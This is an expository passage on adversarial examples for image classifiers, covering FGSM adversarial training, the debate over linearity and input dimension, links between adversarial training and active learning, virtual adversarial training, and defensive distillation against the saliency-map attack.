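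The adversarially trained network's mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. A user therefore couldn't catch most of the remaining adversarial examples by rejecting low-confidence answers.

Adversarial examples also transferred between the two networks. Those made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

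The 17.9% error rate is the network's error against FGSM, the same attack that produced the training examples, and not against every attacker with this budget. FGSM tries only one altered version of each image, at one of the $2^{784}$ corners of the region that an L-infinity budget allows. Training on that attack lowers the loss at the points FGSM reaches, but the loss may still be high elsewhere in the region. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that the network became "somewhat resistant".

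The transfer results already suggest that 17.9% understates the defended network's error under attack. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the ordinary network, but only 17.9% of those made with its own gradients. An attack with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The gap is about 170 test images, which is hard to attribute to sampling error. Training may have made the network's gradients less useful to FGSM as well as making the network more robust. If an image counts as an error when either attack succeeds, the error is at least 19.6%, and could be as high as 37.5% if the attacks fooled entirely different images. Later researchers found that multi-step attacks defeat networks trained on one-step examples.

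### Whether a linear model can learn to resist

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that only models with a hidden layer should be trained to resist adversarial examples. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can be flat around the training images only if all its weights are zero, in which case every image gets the same score. A network with a hidden layer can be flat around each training image and still give different images different scores, because the universal approximation theorem shows that one hidden layer with enough units can represent essentially any function to any desired accuracy.

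The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Goodfellow and colleagues found some related evidence in deep networks, where the last layer is a linear classifier that takes the final hidden layer as its input. When they applied adversarial changes to that hidden layer during training, the network underfitted, as they had expected. Their best results from changing hidden layers never involved the final one.

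Galloway and colleagues tested the claim on logistic regression. They trained the 3-versus-7 model on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$, and it classified about 96% of clean digits and 71% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 1% of FGSM examples for the ordinary model. FGSM is the strongest possible L-infinity attack on a linear model, so here the accuracy under attack is the true robust accuracy at that budget.

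A linear model can classify an image robustly without being flat around it, as long as its margin exceeds $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training can find weights that give many images such a margin, so the claim that linear models lack the capacity to resist is too strong. But 71% is modest for two classes, because a model that always answered "7" would score about 50% under any attack. Galloway and colleagues also found that setting roughly 20 well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced the adversarially trained model to chance, while the ordinary model withstood this attack.

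Weight decay also offered some protection. Galloway and colleagues used a strong L1 penalty and got an FGSM error of 43%, at about the same clean error of 4%. Adversarial training did better, with an FGSM error of 29%, though FGSM was also the attack used in training.

### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Besides the success of FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues used the transfer of adversarial examples between models as evidence for the linearity argument. If networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, they should tend to make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a learned centre. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6%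 of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF and maxout networks was 54.3%.

FGSM gave the RBF network an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. Averaging many models to cancel out their individual quirks hardly helped, as an ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples made to fool the whole group. Both results fit the view that networks share a nearly linear response, though the transfer figures could also have other causes. Goodfellow and colleagues say their hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake.

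Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenge the central step of the argument. They accept that the attacker's effect on the score, $w \cdot \eta$, grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but argue that the ordinary score, $w \cdot x$, grows just as fast if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values. The attacker's share of the total would then stay constant, and a larger image would be no easier to attack.

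To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Causing errors on 99% of the digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Averaged over the image, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 50 times as many pixels barely helped the attacker.

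Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker had to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also see such an image as halfway between the classes. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin argue that they arise when the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. This tilting can happen without any loss of accuracy, and stronger regularisation reduces it.

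The work of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is in effect a reply to Tanay and Griffin, who assume that the typical weight stays the same size as images grow. In neural networks it shrinks, because training usually starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This keeps ordinary activations at a constant size. An attacker who aligns $d$ changes of size $\epsilon$ with these weights shifts the activation by about $\epsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The shift still grows relative to the ordinary activation, but only with the square root of the number of pixels, so four times as many pixels double it. This is slower growth than Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted.

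Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this only for networks before training, so they tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but gradients grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Strong adversarial training with a multi-step attack weakened the dependence on size until it disappeared.

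This last finding makes the two sides easier to reconcile. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines were heavily regularised, and regularisation removed the effect of image size in the CIFAR-10 networks. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for enlarged MNIST digits. Ordinary classifiers were far easier to attack on the enlarged digits than on the originals, but the paper proves that enlargement doesn't make robust classification fundamentally harder, so the weakness must come from training.

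Copying pixels adds no new detail, so these tests don't show what happens with images that contain fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution images from three collections, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They took the most robust model at each size, nearly always an adversarially trained one, and measured the mean squared change needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of images. The change needed fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures from the smallest size to the largest. The square-root rule would give a factor of about 39 if nothing else changed. Larger images were consistently easier to attack, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues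 could not tell whether high-dimensional geometry, the image data or the networks were responsible.

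## How adversarial training resembles active learning

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The comparison draws attention to the source of the altered images' labels, an easily overlooked part of adversarial training.

### Choosing which examples to label

Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the phonemes in a speech recording takes 400 times as long as the recording. Active learning is designed to train an accurate model with fewer labels. The algorithm trains on a few labelled examples, selects further examples that look informative, obtains their labels from a person or another source, and trains again.

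The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. For a digit classifier, these could be the images whose highest class probability is lowest. Settles illustrates this with 400 points from two overlapping classes. A logistic regression model trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, compared with 90% for one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty. On a real task, telling baseball articles from hockey articles, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random sampling and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

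In these examples the algorithm selects from a pool of existing data. An active learning algorithm can also synthesise new inputs and request their labels, which Angluin studied in 1988 as membership queries. Freund, Seung and colleagues note that some Boolean functions and finite automata can be learned efficiently with membership queries but not from random examples. They found the general relevance of these results unclear, because each algorithm works only for a particular kind of function.

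Baum and Lang used synthesised inputs to train small neural networks in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. Settles reports that when they later asked people to label synthesised images of handwritten characters, many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of different characters. The blog post *Active Learning Surveys & Benchmarks* (2018) attributes the decline of query synthesis to this difficulty, since an algorithm needs a good model of the data to produce images that people can label.

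Query synthesis works better when labelling doesn't depend on a person recognising the example. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast. Each query was a combination of a yeast mutant and a growth medium, and the label was whether the yeast grew. The materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments.

### A rule in place of the human labeller

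Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as active learning in which the model can request labels on new points. The labels come from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of a human. If FGSM alters an image of a 3, the altered image keeps the label 3. This avoids Baum and Lang's problem, because every synthesised image lies within $\epsilon$ of a real, labelled image.

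| | Active learning | Adversarial training with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new examples | A pool of unlabelled data, or synthesis | Synthesis within $\epsilon$ of a labelled image |
| Selection rule | Usually the highest uncertainty | The highest predicted loss |
| Labeller | A person or an experiment | A copy of the original image's label |
| Main cost | Labels | Computation |
| Update | Add the example to the training set and keep it | Train on the example once, then make a new one |

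Adversarial training copies each adversarial example's label from the original image, so it can use far more queries than any human could answer. A hundred passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images produce six million labelled adversarial examples, and the training procedure can discard each one after a single update. Szegedy and colleagues kept pools of adversarial examples in use for a while, which was closer to ordinary active learning.

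However, copied labels add no new information about which images belong to which class. Active learning depends on a human labeller's answers being informative when they are unexpected, but the copying rule always returns a label already in the training set. Adversarial training instead adds the assumption that small changes don't alter the class, and applies it where the network currently violates it most.

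### High loss and high uncertainty

FGSM and uncertainty sampling can select very different images. The ordinary maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. If it gives an image of a 3 a 97.6% probability of being an 8, the correct class has a probability of at most 2.4%, so the loss is at least $-\ln 0.024 \approx 3.7$. If it instead gave every digit a probability of 10%, the loss would be only $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. FGSM therefore favours the confident mistake, which uncertainty sampling would rank near the bottom.

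Some active learning rules select examples for their large effect on training instead of their uncertainty. Settles describes one, expected gradient length, that selects the example whose label would change the model's weights most. Since the label isn't available, the rule averages the size of the change over all possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. A confident mistake still scores low, because the model gives the correct label almost no probability. FGSM can target such mistakes only because it starts from a labelled image.

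The L-BFGS attack fits the comparison better on this point, because its examples lie just across the decision boundary, where the network is nearly undecided between two classes.

### When the copied label is wrong

The copied label is correct only if the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST by trying to change the digit that people see. For each of 100 test images, they slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find a close match, then altered the test image to look more like that match, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. They also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

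| L-infinity budget | Automatic alterations that changed the digit | Alterations by hand that changed the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Networks that resist adversarial examples tended to keep an image's original label even when the image had changed enough for people to label it differently. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images, but agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the images altered by hand. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it is measured against the original labels, even for images that people now label differently.

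Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the automatic alterations with a budget of 0.3 that changed the digit, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33%, and those of a network trained against a multi-step attack with the same budget matched on none. These percentages come from only about 21 images. Training with larger budgets consistently made networks worse on such images, which is more convincing evidence.

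These experiments show that alterations within the budgets researchers commonly use on MNIST can change an image's correct label. They don't show how often adversarial training produces such alterations, because Tramèr and colleagues designed theirs to change the digit, while FGSM is designed only to raise the network's loss. After an attack on an ordinary network, people can usually still read the original digit, so copying its label to the altered image is reasonable. The risk of copying a wrong label may grow as training succeeds, because a robust network depends more on features that people also use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 that used a somewhat robust network to create small changes that turned images of one class into another.

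An alteration can also make an image more ambiguous without changing its most likely class. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this as a label error too. Suppose 90% of people see an altered image of a cat as a cat and the rest see a dog. In the paper's analysis, labelling many such images "cat" with full certainty has the same effect as mislabelling about 10% of them.

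Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. They begin with an idealised attack on a classifier that knows the true class probabilities. Apart from a correction that shrinks as the training set grows, the bound is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

$q$ is the average true probability of the original images' labels, so $1-q$ measures how ambiguous those images were. $L$ limits how steeply the true probabilities change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are their smallest and largest curvatures. For small $\epsilon$ the first term dominates, so the bound rises with the attack budget and the ambiguity of the images. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so the formula is better evidence for these two trends than for any particular error rate.

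Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly. A network trained on images with much larger random noise did not, so altering the images was not enough to cause overfitting. Random noise rarely pushes an image towards another class, which fits the label-noise explanation.

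Replacing the copied labels reduced robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. One network was trained adversarially, and a second was then trained on adversarial examples with labels that combined the first network's probabilities with the original label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell 5.93 points with copied labels, from 47.35% at its best to 41.42% at the end of training, but only 0.25 points with the new labels, from 49.05% to 48.80%. This supports the label-noise explanation but doesn't prove it, because less extreme training targets may also reduce overfitting in other ways.

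### Virtual adversarial training

A network that can supply better labels for adversarial examples can also supply labels for unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced a method based on this idea in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Their method uses the network's current prediction on an image as a "virtual" label. It then looks for the small change to the image that alters this prediction most, and trains the network to give the altered image the same prediction as the original.

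Write $p(x)$ for the network's class probabilities on image $x$. The method looks for the change

$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D(p(x),\, p(x+r))$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is about 0.23 if the probabilities of two classes move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and zero if they don't change. The training objective is the usual loss on the labelled images plus a multiple of the average $D(p(x), p(x+r^*))$ over all images, labelled or not.

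A single gradient at the original image can't find $r^*$. The divergence is zero there, which is its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero as well. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. Near the original image, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}r^T H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and it rises fastest along the direction in which $H$ curves most. The algorithm approximates this direction as follows:

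1. Choose a random direction and move the image a tiny distance (0.000001) along it.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at this new point. This is approximately the random direction multiplied by $H$, which turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature.
3. Scale the result to length $\epsilon$ and add it to the original image.

Repeating the first two steps with the new direction would improve the approximation, but one round was enough in practice. The method requires at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

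Miyato and colleagues compared it with a version that skips the search and adds random changes of the same size. The table gives the error rates on unaltered test images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Random changes | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
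| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The search for the worst direction clearly helped, especially when very few images had labels. When all 60,000 MNIST training images had labels, the test error was 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training with an L2 budget, a difference of only seven images. Like Szegedy and colleagues' error rates, these figures don't measure resistance to attack.

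A virtual label can be wrong. If the network takes an unlabelled 3 for an 8, the method trains it to call the surrounding images 8s too. Miyato and colleagues argue that the predictions should be close to the truth when there are many labelled images. Their results with only 100 labels suggest that the method can also work well with few, probably because images of the same digit lie close together. In a two-dimensional demonstration with 8 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the decision boundary at first cut through groups of points of the same class, and training moved it into the gaps between the groups.

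### Selecting images by their distance to an adversarial example

Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, used adversarial examples for active learning, to choose which images people should label. Labelling images close to a decision boundary helps determine where the boundary should run. Ducoffe and Precioso estimate an image's distance to the boundary by the size of a successful adversarial change. The network's confidence is a poor estimate of this distance, since it can be very high for an image that a tiny change would cause the network to misclassify.

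Their method takes a random sample of unlabelled images and attacks each one with DeepFool. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear model around the image, moves the image across that model's boundary, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. A person then labels the images that needed the smallest changes. The method adds each of these images and its adversarial version to the training set with the same label.

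On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 98.02% accuracy with 1,000 labels chosen this way, compared with 95.31% for random selection and 96.41% for uncertainty sampling. It needed 1,210 labels to roughly match the 99.04% it achieved with the full training set. The strongest competing method, which selects images that together cover the data well, needed 1,810. That method did better on images of shoes and handbags, where it needed 860 labels and Ducoffe and Precioso's method needed 1,070. However, it took about seven times as long to select a batch of images in a test on MNIST.

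The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because Ducoffe and Precioso's method gets two training images from each label and most of its competitors get one. On MNIST, 1,210 labels produced 2,410 training images. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary adversarial training on the extra copies. A test that added the selected images without their adversarial versions would separate the two effects.

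The selected images were often useful for training other networks too. When Ducoffe and Precioso trained a larger network on 1,000 MNIST images chosen with the small one, it reached 97.80% accuracy, compared with 94.46% for random images. On a collection of sketches, however, images chosen with the larger network were no better than random ones for training the smaller network. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), a paper on learning from few labels when some classes are rare, cites their method among earlier work.

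Ducoffe and Precioso claim that the adversarial copies cannot corrupt the training set, because an image and its adversarial version share a label by definition. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that two images can be close and still need different labels. But DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and on an ordinary network that change is usually far too small to alter what a person sees. Mislabelled copies are therefore likely to be much rarer in Ducoffe and Precioso's method than in adversarial training with a large fixed budget.

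## Defensive distillation and the saliency-map attack it was built to stop

Defensive distillation replaces the labels a network learns from, whereas adversarial training changes the images and keeps their labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network, recorded the class probabilities it gave to its own training images, and used these to train a second network of the same shape. They reported that this cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Largely the same group had published that attack earlier, and the evidence for the defence depends heavily on how the attack searches for changes to an image.

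### The Jacobian and the saliency score

FGSM changes every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It aims to keep the L0 distance small by changing few pixels, each by as much as necessary. They thought this would suit inputs such as malware, where features are harder to alter than pixels. JSMA is a white-box attack, but it doesn't require the training data.

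FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel. JSMA instead uses the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. For an MNIST digit this gives a table of 10 by 784 numbers, the Jacobian matrix:

$$J_{ji}(x) = \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each entry measures how fast the output for class $j$ rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The attacker computes the table with the chain rule, working through the layers from the pixels to the outputs.

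Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, after rounding each to 0 or 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.37, its output was 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Raising the second input to 0.43, which still rounds to 0, made the output jump to 0.95. The output's derivative with respect to the second input peaks sharply in this region and is small wherever either input is near 0. An attacker who computes this derivative knows where a small change will have a large effect.

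To turn a digit into the wrong class $t$, the attacker looks for pixels that raise the output for $t$ and lower the combined output for the other classes. JSMA scores pixels in pairs. For pixels $p$ and $q$, it computes

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is $-\alpha\beta$ if $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is negative, and the attack ignores all other pairs.

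Very few single pixels would meet both conditions, but a pair can meet them when one pixel offsets a small failure in the other. Suppose brightening the first pixel raises the target output at a rate of 5 but also raises the other outputs at a combined rate of 0.1, while the second pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition alone, but together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, for a score of 26.55. Searching pairs takes longer, since 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs.

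Papernot and colleagues took these derivatives from the logits because the softmax produced extreme values that made the scores less accurate. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the others lose, and $\beta$ always equals $-\alpha$. Logits have no such constraint, so the score's two conditions are separate. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the attack's designers said they used the probabilities when they attacked distilled networks.

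### The greedy loop and the 112-pixel limit

The attack on an MNIST digit repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and choose the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the list of available pixels.
4. Stop if the network now gives the label $t$, if the attack has reached its limit, or if no pixels are left.

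The search is greedy. It picks the best pair of pixels in each round and never undoes a change, so it can miss a smaller set that would have worked.

Papernot and colleagues let the attack alter at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 14.3% of the image. Higher limits barely raised the success rate. They also showed digits to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered. For digits with more pixels altered, the figure fell to 71%.

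Papernot and colleagues tested the saliency-map attack on a convolutional network with 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into all nine wrong classes, making 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and each attempt took less than a second. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Including the failures raises the average to 4.44%, because they changed as many pixels as the limit allowed.

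The attack had the most trouble producing 1s and 7s, perhaps because it could only brighten pixels and these digits have few strokes. A version that darkened pixels instead succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts. Turning 32 pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of about 5.7 and leaves easily visible white specks around a digit that is still legible.

The same paper includes a small trial of adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 JSMA examples to the MNIST training set, trained a new network, and attacked it again. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, they did not renew the examples during training. The new network was still easy to attack, so a different defence could do much better.

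### Distillation and the softmax temperature

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Large networks, and groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, are accurate but take a lot of computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Caruana and collaborators in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, training a small network to reproduce a large one's class probabilities.

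A network's output probabilities contain information that an ordinary label leaves out. For one handwritten 2, a network might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 it might do the reverse. The first 2 evidently looks more like a 3 than a 7. But numbers this small have almost no influence on the training loss, so a second network trained on these probabilities would learn very little from them.

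Hinton and colleagues therefore made the probabilities more even by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and an ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. The logits 4, 2 and 1 show the effect:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
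| 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.329 |

The order of the classes stays the same at every temperature. As $T$ grows, all the probabilities approach $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes.

Soft labels are probability vectors used as training targets, while hard labels name one class. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained large network until its probabilities were soft enough, then trained the small network on them at the same temperature. They then used the small network at $T = 1$.

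On MNIST, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels, but 74 when trained on the large network's soft labels at $T = 20$. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

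A short calculation shows what the small network learns at high temperatures. Let $z_i$ be its logits, $v_i$ those of the large network, and $q_i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probabilities at temperature $T$. The gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

If $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. If the logits for each image also average zero, then $q_i \approx (1 + z_i/T)/N$, and likewise for $p_i$. The gradient becomes

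$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

This is zero when the two networks have the same logits. High-temperature distillation therefore amounts to copying the logits, including the differences between unlikely classes.

### The four steps of defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and the temperature but gave up the compression. Their procedure has four steps:

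1. Train a network on the training images with their hard labels, using a softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run every training image through this network at temperature $T$ and keep the resulting probabilities as its soft label.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

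The first step differs from the method Hinton and colleagues describe, which raises the temperature only after the large network has been trained. A network that trains at a high temperature from the start can adjust its logits to that temperature.

Defensive distillation needs only one extra round of training and doesn't require running an attack, whereas adversarial training needs new adversarial examples for every batch. The finished network has the same architecture and runs at the same speed as an undefended one. Papernot and colleagues had set both as requirements for a defence, along with little loss of accuracy and protection near the training images.

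"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" argues that soft labels should help because a hard label can demand too much confidence. If a sloppy 7 looks like a 1, the first network might give it a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. Training the second network on these probabilities teaches it that the two digits are similar, whereas a hard label would push it to be certain that the image is a 7.

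There is a difficulty with this reasoning that Papernot and colleagues raise themselves. The training loss in step 3 is the cross-entropy between the two networks' outputs, which splits into two parts:

$$H(F(x)) + D(F(x),\, F^d(x))$$

$F$ is the first network and $F^d$ is the second. The entropy $H(F(x))$ doesn't depend on the second network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is smallest when the two outputs are equal. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the first network, including its weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues reply that real training is imperfect and that they observed better behaviour from the second network, so their reply rests on experiments rather than theory.

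### The argument from smaller derivatives

Papernot and colleagues offered two theoretical arguments, which they called an initial step and not a definitive case. One concerns the Jacobian. Differentiating the softmax at temperature $T$ with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T} \left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k F_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

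The factor $1/T$ appears because the softmax divides every logit by $T$. Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. Small changes to the image would then have less effect on the output, so an attacker would need larger changes.

Even for fixed logits, raising the temperature $T$ shrinks the derivative only if the network isn't very confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{T}F_1F_2\,d$, where $d$ is the difference between the slopes of the two logits. If the logits differ by 1, raising $T$ from 1 to 10 shrinks the derivative from $0.197d$ to $0.025d$. If they differ by 10, the same change increases the derivative from $0.000045d$ to $0.020d$, because the probabilities move away from 0 and 1, where the softmax is almost flat.

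The logits also change during training. At $T = 100$, if there are two classes and the correct one has a logit 10 higher than the other, its probability is only 52.5%, so the loss on a hard label remains high. Training can lower the loss by making the logits larger. If the logits and their slopes grow by a factor of $T$, this cancels the factor of $1/T$ in the derivatives, leaving them the same as in an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner later found that the logits grow by about this factor.

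The formula also describes the network at its training temperature, but users and attackers interact with it at $T = 1$. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this gap. Their intuition was that training stores the lower sensitivity in the weights, and that resetting the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

The unchanged order of the classes counts against the argument, because it means the network gives every image the same label at every temperature. An altered image that fools the network at $T = 1$ also fools it at $T = 100$. The temperature setting can change how steep the outputs are, and so how easily an attack finds such an image, but it can't move the decision boundary. Any real gain in robustness has to come from what the network learned in training, which the $1/T$ factor doesn't measure.

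### The argument from stability

The other argument uses a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about when a learning procedure generalises to new data. As the training set grows, the procedure's training loss must approach the lowest achievable value. The procedure must also be stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss on any given input by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the set grows.

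Papernot and colleagues argue that distillation is stable at a suitable temperature. If two training sets differ in a single example, the first networks trained on them will produce nearly the same soft labels, so the second networks will train on nearly the same data. They also argue that distillation minimises the training loss, and conclude that the second network generalises well.

They concede that this doesn't prove that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so training may not find its minimum, and they knew of no good results on whether deep networks meet the theorem's conditions.

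Two further gaps seem more serious. First, a very high temperature makes any network's soft labels nearly even, so labels from two training sets can be close only because they contain little information. Second, generalisation in the theorem means low average loss on new inputs from the same source as the training data, but an attacker chooses the worst input near an image. The ordinary MNIST networks already had over 99% accuracy on new digits, yet almost every attack on them succeeded.

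Carlini and Wagner write that the hope behind defensive distillation was to reduce overfitting. If adversarial examples lie in blind spots that a highly nonlinear network acquires by fitting its training data too closely, reducing overfitting might remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity explanation gives little reason to expect this. Papernot and colleagues seem to have been undecided about the role of overfitting, since they left out a comparison with standard methods against it on the ground that adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting problem.

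### Attack success at each temperature

The experiments used two nine-layer convolutional networks. Without distillation, the MNIST network had a test accuracy of 99.51% and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%. For each dataset, Papernot and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and ran JSMA towards all nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network. The attack could change at most 112 features. On CIFAR-10 a feature is one of a pixel's three colour values, so the limit was 112 of 3,072 features, or 3.6%.

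| Distillation temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At $T = 100$, the attack reached its target in 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. The differences between the MNIST figures from $T = 20$ upwards amount to fewer than ten attempts, so they mean little. (For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives slightly different rates from its table, 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at $T = 20$.)

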